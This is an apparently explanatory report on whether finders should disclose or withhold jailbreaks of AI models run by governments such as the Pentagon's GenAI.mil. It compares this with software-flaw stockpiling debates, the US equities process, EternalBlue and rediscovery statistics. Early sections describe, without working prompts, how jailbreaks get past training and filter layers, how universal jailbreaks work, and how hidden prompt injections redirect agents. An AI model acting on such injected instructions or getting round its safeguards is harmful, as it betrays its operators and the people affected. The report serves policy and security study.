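# Disclosing or Withholding Jailbreaks of AI Models Used by Governments and Other Powerful Actors

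## What a jailbreak is and what its finder can do with it

A jailbreak is an input that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Academics, hobbyists, criminals and AI companies' own testers look for jailbreaks, and anyone who finds one has to decide whether to publish it, report it privately, or keep it. People in computer security have faced the same decision about flaws in ordinary software for some forty years.

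The decision gets harder when a government, an army, a police force or a dominant company runs the model. A report that leads to a fix may protect the public from criminals who would have used the same flaw. The same report may also make the system better at watching or judging the public.

### How safeguards work, and what a jailbreak does to them

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. Some of that text is dangerous, and the model may reproduce it on request. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving certain outputs.

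One safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes it favour the kind they rated well, so it will probably refuse to answer a question about bomb-making. Developers also build attacks and train the model to withstand them. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, says that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers keep finding new failures.

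Filters are programs separate from the model. One may check the user's request and block it before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. A harmful request now has to get past several machine-learning systems, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts the available defences into six stages, from cleaning the training data to screening the finished exchange. Many filters are themselves language models, so they too can misclassify inputs unlike anything in their training data.

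A jailbreak gets a forbidden request past whichever of these layers a system has. A chatbot that refuses a plain request for instructions to make a bomb will answer the same request inside a jailbreak. CNAS distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which work for many different forbidden requests, even in unrelated fields, from non-universal ones, which work for only one or a few. The difference matters a good deal in deciding whether to disclose a jailbreak, because a universal one gives access to everything the safeguards were blocking, including things its finder never thought to ask for.

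The official American definition of a jailbreak is close to the everyday one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as "a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the person using the model. Prompt injection, in the sense most often useful for state systems, is an attack by someone else, who hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads on a user's behalf. The model then follows those instructions against its operator's wishes. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the problem to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel.

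Safeguards have improved. The *International AI Safety Report* reports that the success rate of prompt injections against major new models fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained fairly high.

### Terms from software security

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a system act against the wishes of its maker or operator. An exploit is a working method for doing so. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. A patch is a change that fixes a flaw, usually sent out as an update. Retention means keeping a flaw secret from those who could fix it, and a stockpile is a collection of retained flaws. Rediscovery happens when someone else independently finds the same flaw.

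Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, so they can usually find a flaw and correct it. An AI model learns its behaviour from data, which makes its flaws harder to locate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in *Securing AI* that patches for these flaws are often only partly effective.

"Model exploit" is the general term for a working jailbreak, prompt injection or evasion attack (a change to an input that makes an AI system misread it). It can also cover attacks that extract hidden information from a model.

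In every case, the developer builds the model, the operator deploys it, and the subjects are the people it is used on. The developers of most commercial chatbots keep the model on their own servers and can change it for everyone at once. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run a copy, which the developer can neither recall nor update. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards fairly easily. A ministry that runs its own copy of such a model therefore does not need a jailbreak to get help the model would otherwise refuse, and reporting one to the developer does not change what the ministry can do.

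### What an exploit does to a powerful actor's system

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal. Three of their goals, which they call misuse, integrity violation and privacy compromise, correspond to three quite different things that can happen to a system in the hands of a state or a large company. (Their remaining goal, making a system unavailable, is closer to ordinary sabotage.)

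A jailbreak can make the model help with something forbidden. For example, a police force's chatbot might refuse to compile files on people who are not under investigation, and an officer might use a jailbreak to get a file on a neighbour. The safeguard protects the neighbour from the force's own staff, so fixing the jailbreak would be good for the neighbour. People who think of every safeguard on a state system as a tool of the state tend to miss this case.

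An exploit can also make the system fail against the people it watches or judges. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of face recognition. Photographers who document a protest could alter their pictures before posting them, so that police software does not automatically pick out the protesters but a human viewer still sees a protest. Such uses are hard to judge from the outside because the software cannot detect motive. It cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, as Albert and colleagues point out, so an evasion attack that works for one will probably work for the other.

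Finally, an exploit can reveal what the model was trained on or how it decides. With some face-recognition models, a person can find out whether a particular photograph was in the training data. Albert and colleagues note that this could help someone establish whether they have grounds to sue the company. They also note that if outsiders can't inspect a lender's model, an attack that extracts a copy may be one of the few ways to learn whether it rejects people because of race or gender.

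These categories describe results, and one technique can produce several of them. A prompt injection against an office assistant might make it leak a confidential file or write a false summary, depending on what the attacker wanted. But different results tend to benefit different people. Forbidden help goes to people who can type into the system, who in a state deployment are mostly officials. Evasion and extraction are more often available to the people the system is used on, who may have no other way to contest what it does. So an argument for fixing a jailbreak that gives out weapons advice does not necessarily apply to a photograph altered to evade a system.

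### How far states already use these models

The largest deployment with published figures is GenAI.mil, the AI platform of the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

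Use has grown very quickly. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, who said on September 22 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about 500,000 used it nearly every day. Mazol said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a senior official's claim of more than 2 million users in a single week, which conflicts with Mazol's total of 1.7 million. Mazol's figure may have been out of date, since the Department of War had already counted over 1.6 million users in the first six months. By either count, more than half of the workforce has used the platform.

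Most of this is office work. Lopez's article for the Pentagon's news service, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as the uses of the military ChatGPT, so a jailbreak of such a system is not necessarily a jailbreak of a weapon. But personnel have also set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents on the platform. These are models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision, so a successful prompt injection could lead to an action as well as bad text. And according to Harper, Mazol said the department would extend frontier models, the most capable ones available, to its secret and top-secret networks.

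Outsiders cannot log in to GenAI.mil, but the public uses closely related models every day. Some exploits transfer, meaning they also work on models other than the one they were found on. But not all do, and CSET cautioned that a flaw in one tailored system may be absent from another built on the same base. So a person who jailbreaks the public ChatGPT may have an exploit that also works on the Pentagon's version, but has no lawful way to check.

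Anthropic's Claude is missing from the platform because of a dispute over limits on its use. Vincent reports that the company wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and against uses connected to lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access for lawful purposes. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge ruled illegal in August 2026. The disputed limits were contract terms, not safeguards inside a model, but a developer and an operator that disagree this sharply about what a model should refuse may also respond differently to a jailbreak report.

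China offers an older, harsher example. Albert and colleagues cite a 2019 *New York Times* article by Paul Mozur on 500,000 face scans in one month, in a programme that used AI to profile a minority. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil figures are not directly comparable, because they count staff who type requests, while the Chinese figure counts scans of other people. Counts of how often a system is used on people are more informative about who gains from a fix, and governments have less reason to announce them.

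### The finder's options

Someone who holds a working exploit against such a system can do any of the following.

1. Publish everything, including what others would need to reproduce the exploit.
2. Publish the existence but not the method, for example by showing that a named system fails and how badly.
3. Tell the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have run bounty programmes that pay for such reports, and UK security agencies have backed the idea, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that finders still lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.
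4. Tell the operator, who may be able to add a filter or withdraw the system.
5. Tell a regulator or other third party, such as a court, a journalist or a government testing body. The third party may be less independent than it looks. CNAS proposes that the National Security Agency help to run the intake of jailbreak reports in the United States, and that agency belongs to the same department that operates GenAI.mil.
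6. Keep it unused.
7. Keep it and use it, whether to stay out of a face-recognition system or to steal from one.
8. Sell it to a broker, a company or a state. A developer's bounty is better thought of as a paid form of telling the developer, since the flaw reaches someone who can fix it.

Finders often combine these options. Coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in software security, means telling the maker first, allowing a limited time for a fix, and then publishing. The order matters because publication can't be undone, whereas someone who has kept an exploit can still report it later, provided nobody else finds and uses it in the meantime. The finder also doesn't control what follows a report. In June 2026, word of a jailbreak reached US officials, and within days Anthropic shut off public access to its Claude Fable 5 model.

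Governments that find a jailbreak have the same options. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret.

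## The dispute over governments that stockpile software flaws

An intelligence agency that finds an unknown flaw in Windows can use it to read a foreign general's files, but computers in hospitals and banks at home have the same flaw. If the agency tells Microsoft, the company will fix the flaw for everyone, including the general. If the agency keeps quiet, the hospitals and banks stay safe only as long as nobody hostile learns of the flaw.

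Officials, software companies and civil-liberties groups have argued in public since about 2013 over whether governments should disclose the software flaws they know about or keep them secret. They mostly disagree about how many flaws a state should keep, for how long, and who should decide. Few want governments to keep every flaw or to disclose every one.

### The case for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce ran the hacking unit of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spy agency, before becoming White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017. He argued that the government needs some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", a line that appears in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). A foreign intelligence service probably keeps its software up to date, so an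 agency that could use only publicly known flaws would have trouble breaking into its systems.

Police want software flaws for a different reason. Encryption often keeps them out of suspects' phones, and *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how governments have turned to hacking tools instead. Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau argued in 2014 that using existing flaws is better than legally forcing companies to build in access for the police, because it adds no new weakness. But they also wanted the police to report each flaw to the software's maker and use it only until customers install the fix.

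The best-known military example is Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It used four zero-days in Windows, and if its makers had reported those flaws first, they could not have counted on the attack working.

Two former intelligence employees, Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, added in 2016 that disclosure can expose past operations as well as prevent future ones. Once a company publishes a fix, a target can search its old records for signs that someone used the flaw.

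Joyce himself gave a good reply to much of this in 2016, while still at the NSA. He told a security conference that state hackers rely on zero-days less than people think, because patience and known flaws will get them into most large networks. If so, keeping flaws secret mainly helps agencies get into a few well-defended targets, while everyone who runs the software bears the risk.

### The case for disclosing them

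In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended that the government generally get zero-days fixed quickly. In rare cases, the group would have let the government briefly use a flaw for high-priority intelligence after senior review. The group reasoned that Americans run the same software as everyone else, so leaving a flaw unfixed to spy abroad also leaves Americans vulnerable.

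Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has made the same argument on behalf of software makers. He wants governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this, since its customers blame it for attacks. Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, is the argument's most persistent advocate in the US Senate.

Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that a government can measure the risk it takes by withholding a flaw. She said in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that even Microsoft struggles to find out which medical devices and cash machines contain a given piece of its code. A board of officials would presumably find this even harder.

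Defenders of retention answer that a fix protects people only if they install it and someone hostile would otherwise have got hold of the flaw. On the second point, they can cite a 2017 study by RAND, a research institute, in which one set of secret flaws typically lasted about seven years. How often outsiders rediscover such flaws is a separate, disputed question.

On the second point, releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can locate the flaw by comparing the old version of a program with the new one. Hackers can now use AI to build an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). That makes disclosure more dangerous for anyone slow to update. But the same tools help attackers find flaws that nobody has disclosed, so the speed of these attacks is a better argument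 for faster patching than for secrecy.

### How the United States decides

The US government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 ("equities" are different agencies' interests in a flaw). It barely functioned for the first few years. Michael Daniel, who was Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws and its reviews did not reach the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy. The public learned of the process in 2014, when officials denied a report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic.

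The current rules are in the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter. Its default is disclosure, unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. A flaw goes through these steps:

1. An agency finds a flaw and checks that it qualifies. It must be newly discovered and not publicly known.
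2. The agency sends a description to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting it.
3. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to claim an interest and to agree or object.
4. Agencies that disagree hold talks within seven business days. If those fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.
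5. The board looks for consensus and otherwise decides by majority vote. An agency that loses can contest the decision, which sends the case to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep it, the board looks at it again every year, or sooner if someone else starts exploiting it.

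Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce, Defense, the CIA, the Office of Management and Budget, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The NSA and the military's Cyber Command take part through Defense, and the FBI through Justice. No member comes from outside government, which civil-liberties groups criticised when they first saw the rules in 2016.

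The charter has a long list of questions for the board. The defensive questions cover how widely people use the product, what an attacker would need, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, whether the maker will fix it, and how many users will install the fix. Members also ask how useful the flaw is for spying, policing or military operations, whether the agency could get the same result another way, and whether disclosure would reveal how the agency works. They then consider relations with industry and with foreign governments. The list has no weights or thresholds, so two boards could give identical answers and still reach opposite decisions.

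The board can also choose something between disclosing a flaw and withholding it. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, tell allies about it in secret, or give selected organisations a way to protect themselves without telling them what the flaw is.

Zero Day lists two kinds of flaws that are exempt from the board's decision: those that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement, and those that a foreign government shares under a similar understanding. Agencies still have to tell the board's chair about them. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers has a strong reason to insist on a non-disclosure agreement.

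A purchase can easily bypass the process. In 2016, the FBI paid an outside company to open the iPhone of a gunman who had killed people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

Congress has written only the duty to report into law, so a president can change the rest of this policy after notifying the intelligence committees. A 2017 bill, the PATCH Act, would have made the board permanent, but Congress did not pass it.

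### The published numbers

Officials have long said that the government discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws that go through review. The first count came out in early 2025, when ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reported 39 disclosures to makers or the public in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and 10 were flaws that the board had withheld in earlier years and then reconsidered. No figures for a later year appear to be public, although the law requires a report for every year since 2018.

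The size of the stockpile is hard to estimate from these numbers. If the 90 percent figure held for new submissions in 2023, the board would have retained about three flaws while disclosing 29. But ODNI did not publish the number retained, and the percentage leaves out anything exempt from review. The 10 reconsidered flaws show that the board was holding at least that many at the start of the year. ODNI did not say how long the board had held them or why it changed its mind. If it did so because other hackers had started using them, critics of retention would have much more evidence for their position.

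The law also requires ODNI to report how many of the disclosed flaws the software makers fixed. ODNI could not do so because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. This is a serious gap, since disclosure benefits the public only if the flaw is fixed. A Wyden aide told Zero Day that the public also doesn't know how often the agencies that use flaws outvote the agencies that defend against them.

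### Reform in the age of AI-found flaws

Arguments for reform predate the current AI models. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposed a legal framework to govern disclosure by federal agencies. In early 2025 Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University and a former federal cybersecurity official, warned in Zero Day that the Trump administration could reverse the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw secret unless they had a reason to disclose it.

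AI has since increased the number of flaws involved. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint in April 2026, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. Those 231 bugs are almost six times the number the US government disclosed in all of fiscal 2023. Not all of them would make a usable exploit, but a board that normally meets once a month cannot debate flaws one by one at that rate. The government's own supply is probably growing too, since the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have reportedly used Mythos to probe government code and networks, as CPO Magazine notes.

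Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that this flood requires the government to change how it retains flaws for offensive operations. Daniel's support matters because he oversaw the process under Obama and publicly defended it. The security company Rapid7, which presented its proposals to the White House in June, also calls for an updated process in *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026).

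Ofonagoro reports that the cryptographer Matthew Green expects the supply of flaws to shrink eventually. Green argues that if software makers use AI to find and fix flaws continuously, governments will have fewer left to exploit. An agency that can't easily replace a flaw will be more reluctant to disclose it. But the same AI tools make it more likely that someone else will find that flaw, which is a reason to disclose it sooner.

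The administration has not said how it will handle this. In June 2026, President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, now called Gold Eagle, and gave the NSA a part in forming it. The order does not mention the VEP, so it leaves open whether the NSA may use a flaw reported to the clearinghouse.

### EternalBlue

Critics of retention most often cite the case of EternalBlue, an exploit the NSA built after finding a flaw in Windows file sharing. It could take over a computer across a network without any action by the user. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret.

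In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish and auction stolen NSA hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. According to the *Post*, the NSA warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft. Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, on April 14.

On May 12 a program called WannaCry began to spread between computers using EternalBlue. It encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. It reached more than 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, where hospitals cancelled appointments and turned ambulances away. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

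NotPetya followed on June 27. It looked like another extortion program, but its victims could not recover their data even by paying. It started in Ukraine, spread through multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk, and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate. The United States and Britain attributed it to the Russian military. The leaks and attacks helped bring about the 2017 charter, which The Washington Times (2017) linked to growing concern about the government losing control of its hacking tools.

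EternalBlue shows that a retained flaw can reach an enemy without anyone rediscovering it, so an estimate of the risk that counts only rediscovery will be too low. The Shadow Brokers also released a working exploit, not just a description of the flaw, which saved the attackers most of the work. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of it, so Microsoft and its customers had to hurry.

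The case is weaker evidence for some other claims. WannaCry did not use a zero-day. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days earlier, and the computers that WannaCry infected had not installed it. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw five years earlier, people would have had far more time to update, and many would have replaced their machines before the attack, so the NSA's silence probably increased the damage. But some owners never update, and no disclosure policy would have protected them. NotPetya could also use passwords stolen from infected machines to spread to computers that had the fix.

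No one can estimate from EternalBlue alone how often retained flaws leak, because the number that never leaked is secret. But agencies have lost control of hacking secrets in other cases too. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began to publish a large collection of hacking documents taken from the CIA. The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese group had been using versions of some NSA tools by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared, perhaps after seeing them in an attack. If so, an agency can reveal an exploit just by using it.

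Disclosure also carries a risk of theft, because somebody has to hold the reported flaws until makers fix them. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that a central store of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries". The main difference is how long the risk lasts. A reported flaw should lose its value within weeks or months, while the NSA reportedly held EternalBlue for years.

### China's reporting rule

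The American process covers flaws that the government finds or acquires. China has gone further and, since September 2021, has required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Under the same rules, researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix exists, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

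These rules may well get some flaws fixed faster, and they discourage careless publication. They also give the state early knowledge of flaws in every product they cover, since few companies can write and distribute a fix in two days. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the ministry shares these reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. The government can therefore use the reports for espionage as well as for protecting the public.

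The rules also affect researchers' choices. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used free software, to the volunteers who maintained it, which most security researchers would say was the right thing to do. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

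The Chinese rules weaken the argument that other states might follow an American example of disclosure. But if Chinese agencies see a steady flow of flaws from companies, they are more likely to know about the ones the NSA holds, which strengthens another argument for disclosure. A flaw known to both sides gives the NSA less advantage and leaves Americans more exposed.

### The Playpen prosecutions

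Secrecy about an exploit can also harm the person it is used on. In February 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a website for sharing images of child sexual abuse. Its visitors used Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The FBI kept the site running for about two weeks and used an exploit against visitors' browsers to obtain their real internet addresses, which led to hundreds of prosecutions.

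One defendant, Jay Michaud, asked to see the full code. His lawyers argued that without it their expert could not check whether the FBI had stayed within its warrant, or whether the exploit had left his computer open to others who could have put the images there. Prosecutors replied that they had already given the defence the part that collected the address, and that the exploit only gave access to the computer.

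In 2016 Judge Robert Bryan, of the federal court in Tacoma, accepted that the defence needed the FBI's exploit code and that the government had good reason to keep it secret. He did not force the FBI to reveal the code, but he excluded the evidence that depended on it. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 2017 rather than disclose the exploit. Judges in other Playpen cases refused similar requests, so the argument did not help most defendants.

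Mozilla, whose Firefox browser is the basis for Tor's browser, also went to court. It asked the judge to make the government tell Mozilla about any flaw in Firefox before telling the defence, so that the company could protect its users, but the judge refused.

The charter's list of considerations includes a flaw's value for collecting evidence but not a defendant's ability to challenge that evidence, and no board member has the job of raising the issue. Being unable to challenge the evidence is a different harm from the one in the main dispute, because it falls on someone who faces prison based on what the exploit produced. This harm would remain even if nobody else ever found the flaw.

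### Would the charter cover a jailbreak?

The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the design, configuration or implementation of a technology that someone can exploit to cause unexpected or unintended behaviour. A jailbreak seems to fit this definition. It exploits a weakness in how the developer trained or filtered the model, and it causes behaviour the developer was trying to prevent. A prompt injection that makes an office assistant leak a confidential file fits even better, since leaked data is a familiar kind of harm in computer security.

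But the charter also excludes some things from review, including the misuse of a product's available features to make it operate in a non-standard way. An agency that wanted to avoid review could argue that this covers jailbreaking a chatbot, since a jailbreaker types into the same box as every other user. That reading would be strained, because the government's own standards institute classifies jailbreaks as attacks, but no court or outside body would be there to reject it. The charter also excludes the discovery that a product has no security features by design, which probably rules out review of an open-weight model released without safeguards.

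The requirement that a flaw not be publicly known is also hard to apply to jailbreaks. A flaw counts as known if its maker is aware of it. Every developer knows that its models can be jailbroken in general, but that should not disqualify a specific new jailbreak, just as knowing that programmers make mistakes does not disqualify a specific bug. It is harder to say when two jailbreaks are the same. If an agency rewords a jailbreak that the developer has blocked and it works again, the agency may have found a new flaw or only another way to exploit the old one. The annual figures would depend heavily on how such cases are counted.

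The argument for disclosing software flaws also depends on governments needing the maker's help to protect their own computers. That is less true of AI models. If a jailbreak worked on both the Pentagon's platform and the public version of the same model, the Pentagon could protect its own staff by adding a filter to its platform, without telling the developer, and leave the public exposed.

American policy addresses AI vulnerabilities but does not settle whether agencies should disclose or withhold them. The White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) directed the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to include "AI software vulnerabilities" in their existing procedures by November 2025. It did not define the term or mention keeping such flaws secret, and it exempted national security systems. The administration's AI Action Plan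 recommends that agencies prioritize sharing information about AI vulnerabilities with companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, works with developers on security. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the center had reported two flaws in one of the company's AI agents, which OpenAI fixed within a business day. Because the center exists to help developers, its conduct is a poor guide to what an intelligence agency would do with a jailbreak of a model that a rival army uses. No government appears to have said publicly whether it retains model exploits or whether its rules for software flaws apply to them.

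## How often a secret flaw is found by someone else

An agency that keeps a flaw secret risks someone else finding it. How often that happens matters to everyone in the dispute over stockpiling flaws, but until 2017 they argued about it with very little data.

Two teams published estimates that year, one of roughly 6% a year and the other of 11% to 22%. Most of the gap is probably because the teams counted different things.

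### RAND's private stockpile

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), the RAND study that defenders of retention cite, draws on the records of a working stockpile, which outsiders almost never get to see. Ablon and Bogart received data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 from a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits. They thought the collection was fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold. They counted a flaw as dead once anyone outside the group had mentioned it in public, even if that person didn't realise it was a security problem.

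The 127 exploits with usable dates had an estimated average life of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8). A quarter died within about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No type of flaw or software lasted significantly longer than the others, but so few exploits had died that the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. These results would have given an official no way to pick out the flaws that were safest to keep secret.

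The better-known figure covers the whole stockpile. Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner who checks it at regular intervals and discards any flaws that have become public. With yearly checks, outsiders had found and published 5.76% of the stockpile in the median year. The figure was 0.87% with checks every 90 days, and 40% if nothing was discarded for 14 years. Ablon and Bogart warned that anyone could "prove" a high or low rate by choosing the interval.

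Someone deciding whether to keep one newly found flaw should probably assume a yearly risk of about 13.5%, rather than 5.7%. The higher figure is the constant yearly risk implied by an average life of 6.9 years. At a constant 5.7%, the average flaw would last about 17 years. The 5.7% and the 6.9 years come from the same stockpile but were calculated differently. The 5.7% is a median, so it gives little information about the years with the highest rates, and it includes flaws whose status the researchers couldn't determine.

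All these figures measure public discovery. Clary (2017) pointed out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that critics of stockpiling worry more about rivals who find a flaw and also keep it secret. RAND's data would not record such a find as a death. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap between two secret stockpiles could be higher than the overlap they measured, since both owners want similar flaws and may search in similar ways. It could also be lower, because neither owner needs many flaws in the same target. Clary still concluded that the agencies "may be stockpiling just enough", but a count of public discoveries can't support that conclusion.

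### Duplicate reports to software makers

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software makers' records, which should show a duplicate when two people independently report the same flaw. Of the 2,679 records collected, nearly all for flaws of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
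| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The rediscovery rate for OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained the Heartbleed flaw, is low partly because of poor record-keeping. Two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records list only one of them. Herr and colleagues treat OpenSSL as an outlier and give a range of 10.8% to 21.9% for rediscovery.

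In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Android's rediscovery rate was 20.2% after three months, while RAND's figure for 90 days was less than 1%. Herr and colleagues disagreed outright with RAND's figure, even allowing for the different data.

Their method has its own bias, though, because a second report is normally counted only if it arrives before the fix. Hardly anyone reports a flaw that the maker has already repaired. Some of the clustering in the first month may therefore occur because flaws are fixed early. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, both for this reason and because criminals who find a flaw don't report it. However, some of the duplicates may not be independent, since researchers follow each other's public work and can learn where to look from news of one flaw in a program.

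The table gives the corrected figures. In the first version of the paper, from July 2017, Herr and colleagues relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's public bug database. Google's automated testing system generated many of those duplicates, and others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. After criticism, they went through the Chrome duplicates by hand and kept only those with two different reporters. They applied the same rule to Firefox, and both rates fell by about three percentage points. They also removed a thought experiment that applied their rates to the NSA's stockpile, because nobody outside government knows enough about its contents.

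RAND measured how much of one secret collection became public, while Herr and colleagues measured how often a second person reported a flaw that a maker already knew about. The samples also differ. Skilled specialists chose RAND's flaws because they were useful for breaking in, whereas both professionals and hobbyists could have reported the flaws in Chrome. Duplicates are more common for easy flaws. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that it saw duplicates for 16.9% of its most severe flaws and for more than 25% in each of the next two severity grades.

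A state's flaws are presumably more like those RAND studied. The Shadow Brokers leak is the only public look at an actual state stockpile. Herr and colleagues note that one of five serious NSA flaws in the leak had already appeared in someone else's attacks and been fixed. That would be a rate of 20%, but they advise scepticism about a sample of five from a stockpile of unknown size.

### Whether finding flaws helps at all

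Everything so far assumes that reporting a flaw does some good if someone else would have found it. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned even that. Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher discloses it, the maker releases a fix, but attackers also learn of the flaw and go after everyone who hasn't installed the fix. Call the cost of those public attacks P. If the researcher says nothing and nobody else finds the flaw, there is no cost. If an attacker does find it, there are secret attacks for a while, at a cost S, and then the public attacks happen anyway once the secret gets out. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

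p × (S + P) > P

where p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw.

This condition is hard to meet. The secret attacks would have to do more than 16 times as much damage as the public ones if p is 5.7%, and about seven times as much if p is 12.7%. If p is 40%, RAND's figure for the full 14 years, one and a half times as much would be enough.

Rescorla suspected that p was smaller than any of these. If a program has a vast number of flaws and people find them in random order, two people will hardly ever find the same one. Rescorla checked a public database of flaws and found only weak evidence that the supply was running down. The data were consistent with years of searching having made no measurable difference to the number of flaws left.

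In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment examined the 182 flaws for which Microsoft's security bulletins credited outside finders between 2002 and 2004. Fourteen of them (7.7%) had each been found independently by two or three people, which Ozment confirmed from the finders' own reports or by writing to them. That is too many to be explained by people picking at random from a near-infinite supply of flaws.

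Ozment also explained why the order isn't random. People use similar tools, and they concentrate on the small parts of a program that matter most for security. When someone discovers a new kind of flaw, others look for more of the same kind. In late 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in image-handling software within about three months.

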